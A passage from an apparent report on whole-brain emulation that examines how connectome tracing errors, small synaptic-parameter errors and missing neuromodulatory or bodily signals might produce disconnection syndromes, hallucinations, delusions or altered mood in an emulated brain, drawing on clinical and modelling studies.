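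Damage further forward in the corpus callosum can leave someone unable to carry out a spoken command with the left hand but still able to do so with the right. The left hemisphere understands the command but can't pass it to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. An emulation could have the same problems if split errors cut these axons, even with every neuron in the cortex correct.

Disconnection also plays a part in aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage:

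| Type | Speech | Understanding | Repeating a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | slow and effortful, with few grammatical words | fairly good for simple sentences | poor |
| Wernicke's aphasia | fluent, with many wrong or invented words | poor | poor |
| Conduction aphasia | fluent, with mistakes in the sounds of words | good | poor |

In Broca's aphasia, damage to the left frontal lobe disrupts the planning of speech and grammar. In Wernicke's aphasia, damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe breaks the link between the sounds of words and their meanings, so patients also have trouble noticing their own mistakes.

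The classic explanation of conduction aphasia is a cut in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of axons that runs from the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe. Patients understand a sentence, but its exact sounds can't reach the areas that plan speech. If this explanation is right, conduction aphasia would be the most natural result of split errors. But many patients have damage to the cortex where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which seems to hold speech sounds briefly in memory. Cutting the bundle alone may therefore not produce the full syndrome.

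Broca's aphasia may involve damage to the brain's connections as well as to Broca's area. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned the preserved brains of Paul Broca's first two patients and found damage well beyond Broca's area, in deep fibres that connect the front and back of the brain.

Neglect usually follows a stroke in the right hemisphere. People with neglect ignore things on their left and may eat only from the right half of a plate, although their eyes work. One explanation is that the right hemisphere directs attention to both sides and the left hemisphere mainly to the right. In 2005 Michel Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues briefly produced a similar bias in two patients during awake brain surgery. When they electrically stimulated fibres between the right parietal and frontal lobes, the patients marked the middle of a line too far to the right.

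People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces, though they may know the same people by voice. The usual cause is damage to face-sensitive areas on the underside of the brain, often on both sides or only on the right. A wiring error that cut those areas off from stored knowledge about people could plausibly have the same effect, so an emulation might see a face clearly without knowing whose it was.

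An emulation would have one of these syndromes on its own only if the errors were concentrated in one place, such as a badly stained bundle. Random splits would weaken every long connection. The effect may be closest to traumatic axonal injury, in which a violent movement of the head damages axons throughout the brain. Patients with this injury often think slowly, concentrate poorly and forget things, without losing any single ability completely. A tester who looked only for textbook syndromes could miss this pattern in an emulation.

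Fly simulations suggest how weakened connections might affect an emulation. In the October model, a group of visual neurons that supplies 6.5% of the input to the fly's main escape neuron could trigger that neuron by firing 40 times a second. Another group, which supplies 2.2%, could not trigger it at 40 times a second but could at 80. If split errors removed 63% of the stronger group's connections, its share would fall to about 2.4%, and the fly might escape only when the stimulus was unusually strong. By analogy, a person's emulation might follow clear speech but not a quiet conversation.

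### Damaging a model on purpose

Researchers have long studied brain damage by removing parts of artificial networks. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a small network to map written words to their meanings. Damage to almost any part of the network made it confuse words that looked alike as well as words with related meanings. People with deep dyslexia, a severe reading disorder, make the same kinds of mistakes. It was therefore hard to tell from the type of mistake where the network was damaged.

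Taiji Ueno and colleagues had more success linking symptoms to the location of damage in a 2011 model of spoken language. They built a network with two routes from hearing to speech and trained it to repeat, understand and name words. Damaging the route that corresponds to the arcuate fasciculus impaired repetition but largely spared understanding, as in conduction aphasia. Damage elsewhere produced patterns resembling other aphasias. The researchers designed the wiring in both models themselves, so the results support theories of how damage causes symptoms but can't predict the effect of errors in a particular person's map.

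The October fly model does use a real map. Its builders damaged it in several ways and let simulated flies search for three sources of odour behind a wall:

| Damage | Average sources reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| 4,608 neurons at random (2.7% of the network) | 2.55 |
| All 4,608 neurons of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 0 |
| 30% of neurons at random | 1.30 |
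| 50% of neurons at random | 0.30 |
| The 1% of neurons with the most synapses | 0 |

Without a mushroom body, the fly still walked normally and avoided the wall, but no longer approached odours. This looks like a focal syndrome, but the hand-written steering rule exaggerates the deficit because its only input is a number from the mushroom body. When the researchers fixed that number near its normal value, the damaged fly reached all three odour sources again.

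Removing the most connected neurons nearly stopped the simulated body's legs, and the body fell over in more than half of those runs. Highly connected neurons often have long, branching axons, which tracing errors are most likely to split. Removing neurons at random may therefore underestimate the damage from tracing errors. Proofreaders can reduce the risk by checking the largest neurons first, as the fly teams do.

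In a larger set of arenas, the same researchers shuffled the wiring but kept the number of connections each neuron had and whether those connections were excitatory or inhibitory. The fly with shuffled wiring reached 18% of the sources, compared with 95% for the intact fly. A map can therefore have the right number of connections for every neuron and still work poorly if it links the wrong neurons.

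### Missing synapses and lost memories

Split errors remove whole branches, and missed synapses thin out the remaining connections. There is good evidence that these errors could erase memories. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained mice to balance on a rotating rod, then used light to shrink the synapses that had grown during training. The mice lost much of the new skill.

In a simple model of memory, many memories share the same synapses. When a neuron helps to recall one of them, the useful signal grows in proportion to its number of synapses, *n*, while interference from the *M* other memories grows with the square root of *nM*. The clarity of the memory is therefore proportional to

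$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{nM}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{M}}$$

If software finds 78% of the synapses, as it did on average in the female fly map, clarity falls to 88% of its original value. If it finds only 18%, as it seems to have done for the Kenyon cells, clarity falls to about 43%. In models like this, recall stays good until clarity drops below a critical level, and then many memories fail together. An emulation might therefore remember well with a moderate number of synapses missing, but lose many of its memories if a few more were missing.

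Missing synapses would cause a kind of retrograde amnesia, but perhaps with an unusual pattern. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which helps form memories, usually keep their oldest memories best. They also struggle to form new ones, whereas an emulation with missing synapses might still learn if its learning rules worked.

An emulation's memory losses might depend more on the size of synapses than on the age of memories. Bates and colleagues discarded apparent synapses whose receiving side was very small in the images, because only about 10% of those they checked were real. That was sensible, but it also removed some real synapses. If recent memories depend more on small, new synapses, they would be lost first.

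### What merge errors resemble

When software merges two neurons, the model treats them as one cell that receives the inputs of both and sends its output to the targets of both. If each neuron has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two original cells provide two million routes from an input to an output. The merged cell provides four million, half of which did not exist in the original pair.

The merged cell can also have the wrong effect on its targets. For the fly, Bates and colleagues added up the evidence from all of a neuron's synapses and assigned the whole cell one neurotransmitter. If the software merged an excitatory neuron with an inhibitory one that had fewer synapses, this method could make all the inhibitory neuron's connections excitatory in the model. Enough errors of this kind could raise the risk of seizures.

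Merges may affect only a small share of neurons and still be numerous. In *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert checked 500 neurons of a common type and found that six, or 1.2%, were merged with another cell or a stray piece of axon. The same rate in a map of a human brain would affect about a billion neurons.

Synaesthesia, in which people have extra sensations such as seeing a particular colour with each letter, may be one human parallel to wiring errors. Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard proposed in 2001 that it comes from extra connections between neighbouring brain areas for letters and colours. Some imaging studies found stronger connections in people with synaesthesia, but a 2015 review by Jean-Michel Hupé and Michel Dojat found no convincing evidence of any difference in their brains. LSD can cause similar experiences within hours, which is too fast for new long-range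 connections to grow, so too little inhibition of ordinary connections may be enough to cause synaesthesia.

Even if extra connections cause synaesthesia, random merges would probably not reproduce it. A person who sees A as red usually sees it as red for life, which requires many neurons to link the same letter to the same colour. Random merges would link unrelated cells and more likely add noise. A systematic error could have a larger effect, for example if the software repeatedly merged axons from two bundles that run side by side.

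Injured nerves may be a better comparison. After facial paralysis, regrowing fibres sometimes reach the wrong target, so a person's eye closes when they smile or waters when they eat. In trigeminal neuralgia, a light touch on the face can set off severe pain. One theory is that damaged insulation lets signals jump from touch fibres to neighbouring pain fibres, which closely resembles a merge error. By analogy, a few merges in the wrong place could make an emulation feel pain at a harmless touch, if it can feel anything. Builders worried about suffering might therefore choose software that cuts doubtful joins, even though this would leave more fibres disconnected.

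### Effects at a distance, and recovery

A correctly mapped region can still malfunction if another region sends it too little input. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this diaschisis in 1914. After a stroke on one side of the cerebrum, for example, blood flow and metabolism often fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which has lost much of its usual excitatory input.

The October fly model showed a similar effect. Removing the mushroom body cut the firing of DNa02, a steering neuron elsewhere in the brain, by more than half. Restoring the number that controlled approach didn't restore this firing, so the change in the fly's behaviour was probably not the cause. In a 2009 model of the human brain's long-range connections, Jeffrey Alstott and colleagues found that simulated damage near the brain's midline, or where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, disturbed activity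 far away, while damage to primary sensory or motor areas had more local effects. Testers who found an abnormally quiet region in an emulation would therefore also need to check the regions that send it signals.

Many stroke patients improve, especially in the first few months. Part of the improvement comes from reduced swelling and restored blood flow, which have no equivalent in an emulation. The rest depends on plasticity, as distant regions regain their activity, surviving pathways take over lost functions, and some axons sprout new branches.

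An emulation that could only change the strength of existing synapses might partly recover. When Ueno and colleagues retrained their language model after damage to the repetition route, the other route took over some of its function. But the synaptic scaling rule described earlier multiplies each weight, so it cannot restore a missing connection, whose weight is zero. With only 37% of the axons between two regions intact, the remaining connections would also have to become about 2.7 times as strong to restore the total input, far more than the 20% limit that Bachmann and colleagues tested. An emulation with fixed weights, like most of the fly models, could not recover at all.

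Unlike doctors, engineers may be able to restore a missing branch. Unless a section was lost, the branch is still in the images, and better software may find it later. Restoring it would be safest before the emulation has learned much. If the surviving connections have already grown stronger to compensate, adding the missing ones back could make the total input too strong, unless the engineers also reset the weights.

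### Testing reconstruction on a brain with known wiring

Researchers need to know the true wiring to judge a reconstruction properly, and they never fully know it for a real brain. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, has designed the Brain Emulation Challenge to avoid this problem. The foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes the challenge, which the foundation was preparing to launch in December 2025.

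The organisers first grow a synthetic brain in software, with realistic branching neurons. They choose and tune its synapses and train it to perform a secret function. They then simulate the data an experimenter would collect from it, including electron microscope images and recordings of activity, with adjustable noise and flaws. Competitors must build a working emulation from these data alone.

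The main score depends on whether the emulation performs the hidden function, with further scores for how closely its activity and structure match the original. This scoring could catch a map that has few errors but lacks connections essential to the function. The organisers could also add known numbers of splits, merges and missed synapses to a correct map and measure how many of each the emulation can have and still perform the function. The results would replace some of the guesswork about syndromes with data.

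The Carboncopies Foundation acknowledges that success on a synthetic brain doesn't guarantee success on a real one. Simulated images may lack the stains, tears and strange shapes that cause software errors in real images. A small synthetic circuit also can't contain a 100 mm axon. It therefore wouldn't reveal the kind of disconnection that seems most likely in a human emulation, unless the organisers raised the error rate on its longest connections to match the rate expected for long human axons.

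## Could small parameter errors produce hallucinations and delusions?

Even with a perfect wiring map, builders would have to set the connection strengths. In models of small brain circuits, errors of 3 to 9% in a few of these strengths can blur a memory or make one appear from nothing. Nobody knows whether errors that small would make a whole emulated brain psychotic, but the models and the experiments on people suggest which errors are most worrying.

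A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite overwhelming evidence against it. Both are symptoms of psychosis, which is common in schizophrenia, a long-term illness that can also reduce motivation and disrupt thinking.

### Weighing expectation against evidence

Eyes and ears deliver noisy, incomplete signals, and the brain seems to fill the gaps with what it expects. *Errors or Adaptations?* (2026), a critical review of this idea in psychiatry, describes an experiment in which researchers led people to expect the song "White Christmas" and then played them white noise. Some of the listeners reported hearing the song.

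One theory holds that the brain weights expectation and evidence by their precision, the reliability given to a source of information, equal to one divided by its variance. If both are Gaussian (bell-shaped) estimates of the same quantity, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\pi_e\,\mu_e + \pi_s\,\mu_s}{\pi_e + \pi_s}$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the expected value, $\mu_s$ is the value that the senses supply, and $\pi_e$ and $\pi_s$ are their precisions. Suppose that 1 stands for a clear tone and 0 for silence. A person expects a tone, the room is silent, and the person reports a tone if the combined estimate reaches 0.4:

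| Precision of expectation | Precision of evidence | Estimate | Reports a tone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

Only the ratio of the two precisions affects the estimate. Too much trust in expectations can therefore produce the same false tone as too little trust in the senses, and a tester who knew only what the person heard couldn't tell which error had caused it.

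The size of error needed to cause a hallucination depends on how close the person already was to the threshold. If the expectation has a precision of 1, the precision of the evidence has to fall to 1.5 before the person reports a tone. That is a loss of more than 60% for someone who starts at 4, but only about 6% for someone who starts at 1.6. The same construction error might therefore cause hallucinations in one person's emulation but not in another's.

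### Hearing a tone that never played

*Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) tested the theory on 59 people. Of these, 15 had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a psychotic illness but heard none, 15 heard voices daily without a diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither.

On each trial, a checkerboard appeared on a screen and the participant pressed a button to say whether a tone had sounded in the background noise. At first the tone usually sounded, just loudly enough for that participant to detect, so participants learned to expect it whenever they saw the checkerboard. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the researchers made the tone fainter or left it out more and more often.

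All four groups sometimes reported a tone that had not played. The people who heard voices in daily life made this error more often and with more confidence, whether or not they were ill. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that a person would detect it about a quarter of the time.

Powers and colleagues then fitted a model in which a number, ν, sets the weight of expectation relative to evidence. At ν = 1 the two count equally, so the first two rows of the table correspond to values of 0.25 and 1. People who heard voices had higher values of ν, again whether or not they had a psychotic illness. People with a psychotic illness were worse at noticing that the link between checkerboard and tone had become unreliable. Strong expectations may therefore help explain why people hear voices, but not why only some of them need treatment.

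Brain regions that respond to real tones were more active when people reported hearing a tone that wasn't played than when they correctly reported silence. This is evidence against the explanation that people who hear voices are simply readier to press "yes", but it isn't conclusive, because imagining a sound can also activate the auditory cortex. The study also can't establish whether strong expectations cause voices or years of hearing voices strengthen expectations. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) cites a similar result in people at high risk of psychosis, which makes it less likely that long illness or its treatment explains the effect.

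The effect may also depend on what the sounds mean to the person. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026) reports that people revise their beliefs faster when the material is personally threatening. If this carried over to emulations, a laboratory test of a calm emulation might not predict how it would behave when frightened.

### Counting the same evidence again

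Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève have proposed a different mechanism, circular inference. Sensory regions send excitatory signals to regions that interpret them, and those regions send excitatory signals back. Inhibition normally cancels the part of the returning signal that only repeats what the sensory regions sent. If inhibition is too weak, the brain may count the same information several times, as if it were new evidence each time.

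For a question with two possible answers, the natural unit of evidence is the log-odds, $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. If an echo adds α extra copies of the sensory evidence, a simplified version of the model gives

$$L_{\text{belief}} = L_{\text{expectation}} + (1+\alpha)\,L_{\text{evidence}}$$

Suppose a person has no prior expectation and the evidence favours one answer by 60 to 40. Counting that evidence once gives 60% confidence. Counting the same evidence three times gives 77%, and counting it ten times gives 98%.

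Jardri, Duverne and colleagues looked for this in 25 patients and 25 healthy people (*Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, 2017). In each of 240 trials, participants were given an expectation by two baskets whose sizes indicated which of two lakes a fisher preferred. They then saw the evidence, which was how many red and black fish each lake contained, and rated how likely it was that a red fish had come from one lake rather than the other.

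When one lake had only slightly more red fish, patients' confidence changed far more than counting the evidence once could explain, however much they trusted it. The researchers compared three models using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Circular inference scored 1,220, a model that only weighted the two sources scored 5,293, and plain Bayesian reasoning scored 8,464.

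The patients greatly over-counted the fish. They over-counted the baskets no more than healthy people did, and gave the baskets less weight, perhaps partly because they had to remember them. Patients who over-counted the fish more tended to have worse delusions (a correlation of 0.61) and hallucinations (0.47).

The circular model also fitted the healthy group best, so a little circularity may be normal. *Circular inference in bistable perception* (2020) applies the same idea to healthy people looking at an ambiguous figure. Weak inhibition may not be enough to increase circularity. Researchers also suspect weakened inhibition in autism, but *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* (Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues, 2021) found no extra circularity in that group. None of these experiments measured inhibition directly, so builders can't use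 them to work out how accurate an inhibitory synapse has to be.

### Memory circuits with weakened inhibition

In a simulated circuit, researchers can change a synapse by a known amount. *Linking Microcircuit Dysfunction to Cognitive Impairment* (Murray, Anticevic and colleagues, 2012) simulates working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. The model has 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons, and each excitatory neuron responds most strongly to one location on a circle. When a cue appears, the neurons tuned to its location start firing and keep one another firing after it disappears. Inhibition stops the patch of activity from spreading.

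The researchers weakened the excitatory synapses onto inhibitory neurons by 3.25%, which reduced feedback inhibition. The patch became wider and the remembered location drifted faster. A distracting cue about 75 to 120 degrees away, which had no effect on the normal circuit, pulled the memory towards it. When they weakened the synapses further, patches appeared at random without any cue. These were in effect memories of cues that had never been shown.

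In this circuit, the balance between excitation and inhibition mattered more than the strength of either. Weakening the synapses between excitatory neurons in the right proportion kept the patch at its normal width. Strengthening the inhibition of excitatory neurons by just 2% also brought its width close to normal.

The effects of reducing excitation and inhibition together do not always cancel out. Loh, Rolls and Deco (2007), in *A Dynamical Systems Hypothesis of Schizophrenia*, simulated a network with a quiet resting state and separate groups of neurons for different memories. When they reduced the excitatory currents through NMDA receptors by 4.5% and the inhibitory currents through GABA receptors by 9%, both the resting state and the memories became less stable. In a simulated minute without any cue, activity moved between the resting state and two stored memories. Loh and colleagues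 suggest that similar jumps in the temporal lobe could produce hallucinations and bizarre trains of thought.

These percentages probably overstate how fragile real circuits are. Murray and colleagues point out that all excitation between neurons in their model passes through NMDA receptors, and that routing some of it through AMPA receptors would make the circuit more tolerant. The same small circuit in their model also both switches a memory on and represents its exact location. Dividing these jobs between two groups of neurons might make false memories less likely, though blurring would remain sensitive to the balance between excitation and inhibition.

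Other models suggest that isolation makes such faults worse. *Modeling the contribution of theta-gamma coupling to sequential memory, imagination, and dreaming* (2024) describes a network in which halving the strength of some inhibitory synapses made separate remembered episodes appear at once, mixed together. This happened only when the network was cut off from outside input, and it still recalled the stored sequence correctly when given a cue. An emulation with a similar fault could pass a memory test but become confused when it received no outside input.

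Sensory isolation may cause hallucinations even without a parameter error. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost much of their sight see vivid images that aren't there. *The information theory of developmental pruning* (2021) cites a model of the syndrome by Reichert and colleagues, in which homeostatic plasticity reactivated stored images after the network lost its visual input. An emulation that ran for a while without visual input might hallucinate for the same reason, if its neurons regulated their own activity.

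### Ketamine as a temporary receptor error

Ketamine, which mainly blocks NMDA receptors, provides human evidence that a change to one type of receptor can produce experiences like those of psychosis. In 1994 John Krystal and colleagues gave low doses to 19 healthy volunteers, who developed distorted perceptions, odd or suspicious ideas, disorganised thinking and flattened emotions. The effects faded soon after the infusion ended. Unlike patients with anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the volunteers had no inflammation or fever that might have contributed to their symptoms.

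Murray and colleagues used ketamine to test their model. Volunteers saw two or four locations, remembered them for 16 seconds, and then judged whether a test location matched one of them. If ketamine blurs memories as weakened inhibition does in the model, people should wrongly accept locations close to the remembered ones, but not distant ones. Volunteers given ketamine did so, and did not miss significantly more true matches. If the drug had created memories at random locations, they should also have accepted distant locations more often.

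The researchers adjusted the decision-making part of the model until its error rates resembled the volunteers', so the close numerical match is weak evidence for the model. But the fact that only nearby errors increased does support it.

Ketamine is only a partial parallel to a construction error. At these doses it distorts perception much more often than it makes people hear voices. In 2015 Powers and colleagues described a few healthy volunteers who heard voices or music on ketamine while lying in a brain scanner, and suggested that the lack of varied stimulation contributed. Nobody knows exactly how much the drug weakened each kind of synapse in these people, so the experiments do not support any particular safe limit for errors in an emulation. They do make it plausible that a wrong receptor setting could cause psychotic symptoms in a copy of a healthy adult, even if the wiring was correct.

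### Pruning a network until it produced words

The brain removes many synapses during adolescence, shortly before schizophrenia typically begins. The psychiatrists Thomas McGlashan and Ralph Hoffman suspected that in schizophrenia this pruning goes too far. McGlashan and Hoffman (2000), in *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Developmentally Reduced Synaptic Connectivity*, describe a simulated network that recognised words in unclear speech by using earlier words to predict later ones. They removed its connections, starting with the weakest:

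| Estimated share of synapses removed | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | recognised more words correctly |
| More than 35% | recognised fewer and fewer words |
| More than 40% | also produced words during silence |

The false words appeared quite suddenly at around 40%. Changing the excitability of the remaining units could remove these words, but the network still recognised speech poorly. Antipsychotic drugs often have a similar effect in patients, helping more with voices than with thinking.

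Hoffman and McGlashan acknowledged in *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply* that their simulated network had only 148 units and that its "hallucinations" were limited to one word, which emerged in response to outside input.

The idea still led to a test in people, which found that patients who heard voices had a similar pattern of difficulty with unclear speech, while other patients with schizophrenia did not. The review *Hallucinations* describes a 2006 comparison in which an over-pruned network, with its dopamine effects reduced to compensate, best matched the patients who heard voices.

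*Towards an Integrative Account of Potential Mechanisms* (2025) cites brain scans of people at risk of psychotic symptoms showing lower synaptic density in upper frontal areas but higher density in sensory areas. These results don't support a shortage of synapses throughout the brain.

A scan that misses small synapses would resemble this kind of pruning. The software behind the female fly map missed 22% of real synaptic links on average, which is within the range that improved the word network. For the outputs of Kenyon cells, it seems to have missed about 82%, far beyond the range in which false words appeared. We can't infer from a network of 148 units where the limit lies in a human brain. But if the limit is equally abrupt there, a slight difference in scan quality could determine whether an emulation seems well or hears voices.

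### From a strange experience to a delusion

A false perception doesn't always lead to a false belief. Many people who hear a voice in an empty room conclude that they imagined it. Max Coltheart and colleagues have therefore argued that a delusion needs two separate factors, one that prompts a strange idea and one that prevents the person from rejecting it.

People with Capgras syndrome believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their husband or wife. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that these patients recognise the face but no longer have the emotional response that normally comes with it. Ellis and colleagues tested this in five patients in 1997 by measuring tiny changes in sweating. Familiar faces normally cause a larger response than strangers' faces, but in these patients they did not.

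The missing response can't fully explain the Capgras delusion, because some people with damage low in the frontal lobes also lack the response but don't have the delusion. Supporters of the two-factor account infer that Capgras patients also have trouble evaluating beliefs, which they often link to damage in the right frontal lobe.

Some invented numbers illustrate why a second factor might be necessary. Suppose the odds that a man's wife is an impostor are one to a million, and the missing emotional response is 1,000 times as likely if she is an impostor. The odds rise to only one to 1,000, so a sound reasoner would still reject the idea. If circular inference made his brain count the evidence three times, the odds would be 1,000 to one in favour of an impostor. Over-counting could therefore be one form of the second factor, though nobody has established this for Capgras syndrome.

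Some critics of the account think that a single disturbance in how the brain responds to unexpected events could cause both the odd experience and the belief. Supporters also have no agreed test for the second factor, so they can easily infer it after the fact from the delusion itself.

In an emulation, split errors in the connections between the face areas and the regions that produce emotional responses might be the first factor. The emulation might then say that its wife felt like a stranger, while knowing that she was not. A further error affecting its judgement could turn the feeling into a delusion.

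Testers would also have to check whether a strange belief was true. An emulation that met a simulated version of its wife and called her an impostor would have some justification. Patients with psychosis often believe that other people can read their thoughts or control their actions, and engineers could do both to an emulation.

### Are expectations too strong or too weak?

The results of Powers and colleagues suggest that people who hear voices rely too much on their expectations, whereas those of Jardri and colleagues suggest that patients rely on them too little. Visual illusions provide some evidence for the second view. Most people who look into a hollow mask see a face that bulges outwards, because they expect faces to do so. Many people with schizophrenia see that the mask is hollow. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* explains that people should be less susceptible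 to such illusions if they over-count sensory evidence, and more susceptible if they over-count expectations. But Jardri and colleagues note that not every study finds people with schizophrenia to be less susceptible.

Recent work suggests that both views may be partly right. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) supports the strong-expectations view, specifically for expectations that people bring to the experiment. It suggests that earlier findings conflict partly because some experiments supplied the expectations and others did not. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (2026) reports that changes in prediction among people prone to psychosis depend on the task. It also offers a possible explanation, that weak expectations about simple sensations make random signals seem important,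 and the brain compensates by relying more on its general beliefs.

That explanation is plausible, but a theory that allows weak expectations at one level and strong ones at another can fit almost any result. The weighting formula has the same problem. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) notes that false perceptions could come either from overconfident expectations or from too little trust in the senses, so a researcher who already knows that a patient heard a voice can always find precisions that would produce the hallucination.

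Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, tried to make the theories easier to reject. People prone to hallucinations tend to report sounds more readily in listening tests, and are more confident when they report a sound that wasn't there. Buck and colleagues simulated listeners with various faults and checked which faults reproduced both findings:

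| Fault in the simulated listener | Readier to report a sound? | More confident in false reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier senses | no | yes |
| Learns too fast | no | yes |
| Learns too slowly | no | no |
| Expects sounds from the start and learns too slowly | yes | yes |
| Learns more when a sound occurs than when it doesn't | yes | yes |
| Learns more from rewards than from their absence | no | yes |
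| Learns more when a sound occurs and brings a reward | yes | yes |

A strong expectation can be defined as slow learning, meaning that the listener keeps old beliefs despite new evidence. Slow learning reproduced the two findings only when the listener also expected sounds before the test began.

Most existing experiments can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because they keep the chance of a sound constant and give any reward for correct answers. Buck and colleagues propose independently varying the chance of a sound and the reward for reporting one. In simulations, each explanation then produces a distinct pattern. Until such experiments rule out some of the explanations, a model's good fit to patients' past behaviour is weak evidence for it. Predictions that researchers later confirmed, such as the difficulty with unclear speech, deserve more weight.

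### Which settings would have to be wrong?

If the theory is right, precision depends on how strongly neurons respond to particular inputs, which in turn depends on receptors, inhibition and neuromodulators such as dopamine. An emulation therefore need not have a separate setting for precision. *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events* (2026) proposes that the frontal cortex generates predictions, the thalamus passes on sensory information, and the striatum adjusts the weight given to each. An error in any of these regions could upset the balance between predictions and sensory information.

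Builders could introduce the faults from the simulations in fairly ordinary ways:

| Setting | Error that caused trouble in a simulation | How it might happen in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory synapses onto inhibitory neurons | 3.25% too weak | the builders give all excitatory synapses the same average strength |
| NMDA and GABA currents | 4.5% and 9% too weak | the builders reduce both to keep firing rates normal |
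| One group of inhibitory synapses | 50% too weak | the model treats one type of inhibitory cell incorrectly |
| Number of weak synapses | more than 40% missing | the scan misses small synapses |

The first two errors are too small for builders to rule out at present. Even a 50% change in the strength of inhibition barely affected the predictions of Shiu and colleagues' fly model, so a test of feeding behaviour would be far too crude to detect a 3% error in a memory circuit.

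Still, a 3% error in an emulated human brain might have no effect, since healthy people presumably differ by more than that in many of these parameters. As in the lobster circuits, much would depend on whether other values compensated for the error. No simulation has yet traced an error of known size from a receptor through a whole perceptual system to a hallucinated voice, so any threshold for a human emulation would be a guess.

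Testers could not rule out psychosis by checking the average firing rate alone. In the network of Loh and colleagues, a memory is a group of neurons (80 in one version) firing at about 30 spikes a second instead of about 2. If such a group became active by mistake in a region of a million neurons averaging 2 spikes a second, the region's average would rise by only about 0.1%. The group would also fire in much the same way whether a real cue or random noise had set it off. To recognise a false memory, testers would have to know which neurons were active and whether anything in the outside world justified their activity.

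The balance between expectation and evidence can also change without changing total precision. In the first example, the precisions were 1 and 4, and the estimate was 0.2. If both were 2.5, the total would still be 5, but the estimate would be 0.5 and the person would report a tone. If firing rates roughly follow precision, one pathway would fire more and the other less, and the average over both would stay the same, so homeostatic plasticity that kept the average constant would not correct the shift.

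Some faults would be easier to notice. In Murray and colleagues' model, weakened inhibition also raised the resting firing rates of both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Testers could look for such changes. They could also record the emulation during silence, since the network with the halved inhibitory synapses went wrong only without outside input.

Delusions might last even after engineers corrected the faulty setting. *Attractor cortical neurodynamics, schizophrenia, and depression* (2021) suggests that when unrelated thoughts keep occurring together, the brain may eventually link them in long-term memory and form a false belief. An emulation that could learn might form false beliefs in the same way, and might still believe a hallucinated voice was real after it stopped hearing it.

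## What would missing chemistry and body signals do to mood, drive and pain?

Current whole-brain models leave out most of the brain's slower chemistry and nearly everything the brain normally receives from the rest of the body. In people, losing one of these chemical or bodily signals can cause complete stillness and silence. Some of these patients later describe terror, and others say their minds were empty. An emulation missing the same signal might look like a program that had stopped working.

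### Levels and receptors that a wiring map does not show

Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine often have effects that last much longer than an ordinary synaptic signal. Small groups of cells deep in the brain release most of them over wide areas. Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, can also act slowly and at a distance. Hormones reach the brain through the blood. The brain also receives interoceptive signals about the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing and the fullness of the stomach.

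An electron microscope can show a fibre that releases dopamine, but not how much dopamine surrounds the cells nearby. To a first approximation, the share of receptors that a chemical occupies is

$$\frac{c}{c + K}$$

where *c* is its concentration and *K* is the concentration that fills half the receptors. Suppose the true value of *c* equals *K*, so that half are occupied. A builder whose guess was ten times too low would have 9% occupied, and one whose guess was ten times too high would have 91%. The type of receptor is just as important. In the striatum, dopamine makes cells with D1 receptors easier to excite and cells with D2 receptors harder to excite.

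Some of these signals also travel between neurons that share no synapse. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) worked out which of the worm's 302 neurons could signal to one another through neuropeptides. They needed data that no scan provides, including which genes are active in each type of neuron and which peptides activate which receptors in laboratory tests. Even if peptides act only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, they could link 34% of all possible pairs, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the peptide links joined neurons that also shared a chemical synapse.

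That map shows which routes peptides could take, but not how much a neuron releases or when. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals also act mainly outside the worm's synaptic wiring. *Endocrine cybernetics* explains that researchers would still have to map the fly's receptors and measure how far each chemical spreads.

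### What current models do instead

Neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (an insect relative of noradrenaline) are simple excitatory cells in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues and in the one in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. In both models, a dopamine spike slightly excites the next cell for a few milliseconds but doesn't change how that cell responds to other inputs.

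Asis added one effect of dopamine to such a model, the weakening of synapses that store odour memories. The simulated fly had no sensors for pain or shock, so he delivered punishment by directly activating 12 dopamine neurons. He couldn't test reward because sugar activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward. Another group had reported that about 200 of these neurons responded when synapses were stronger, but when Asis repeated the protocol, at most 17 did. His model could learn from punishment but not from sugar. By analogy, a human emulation might have all the wiring for pleasure but never activate it.

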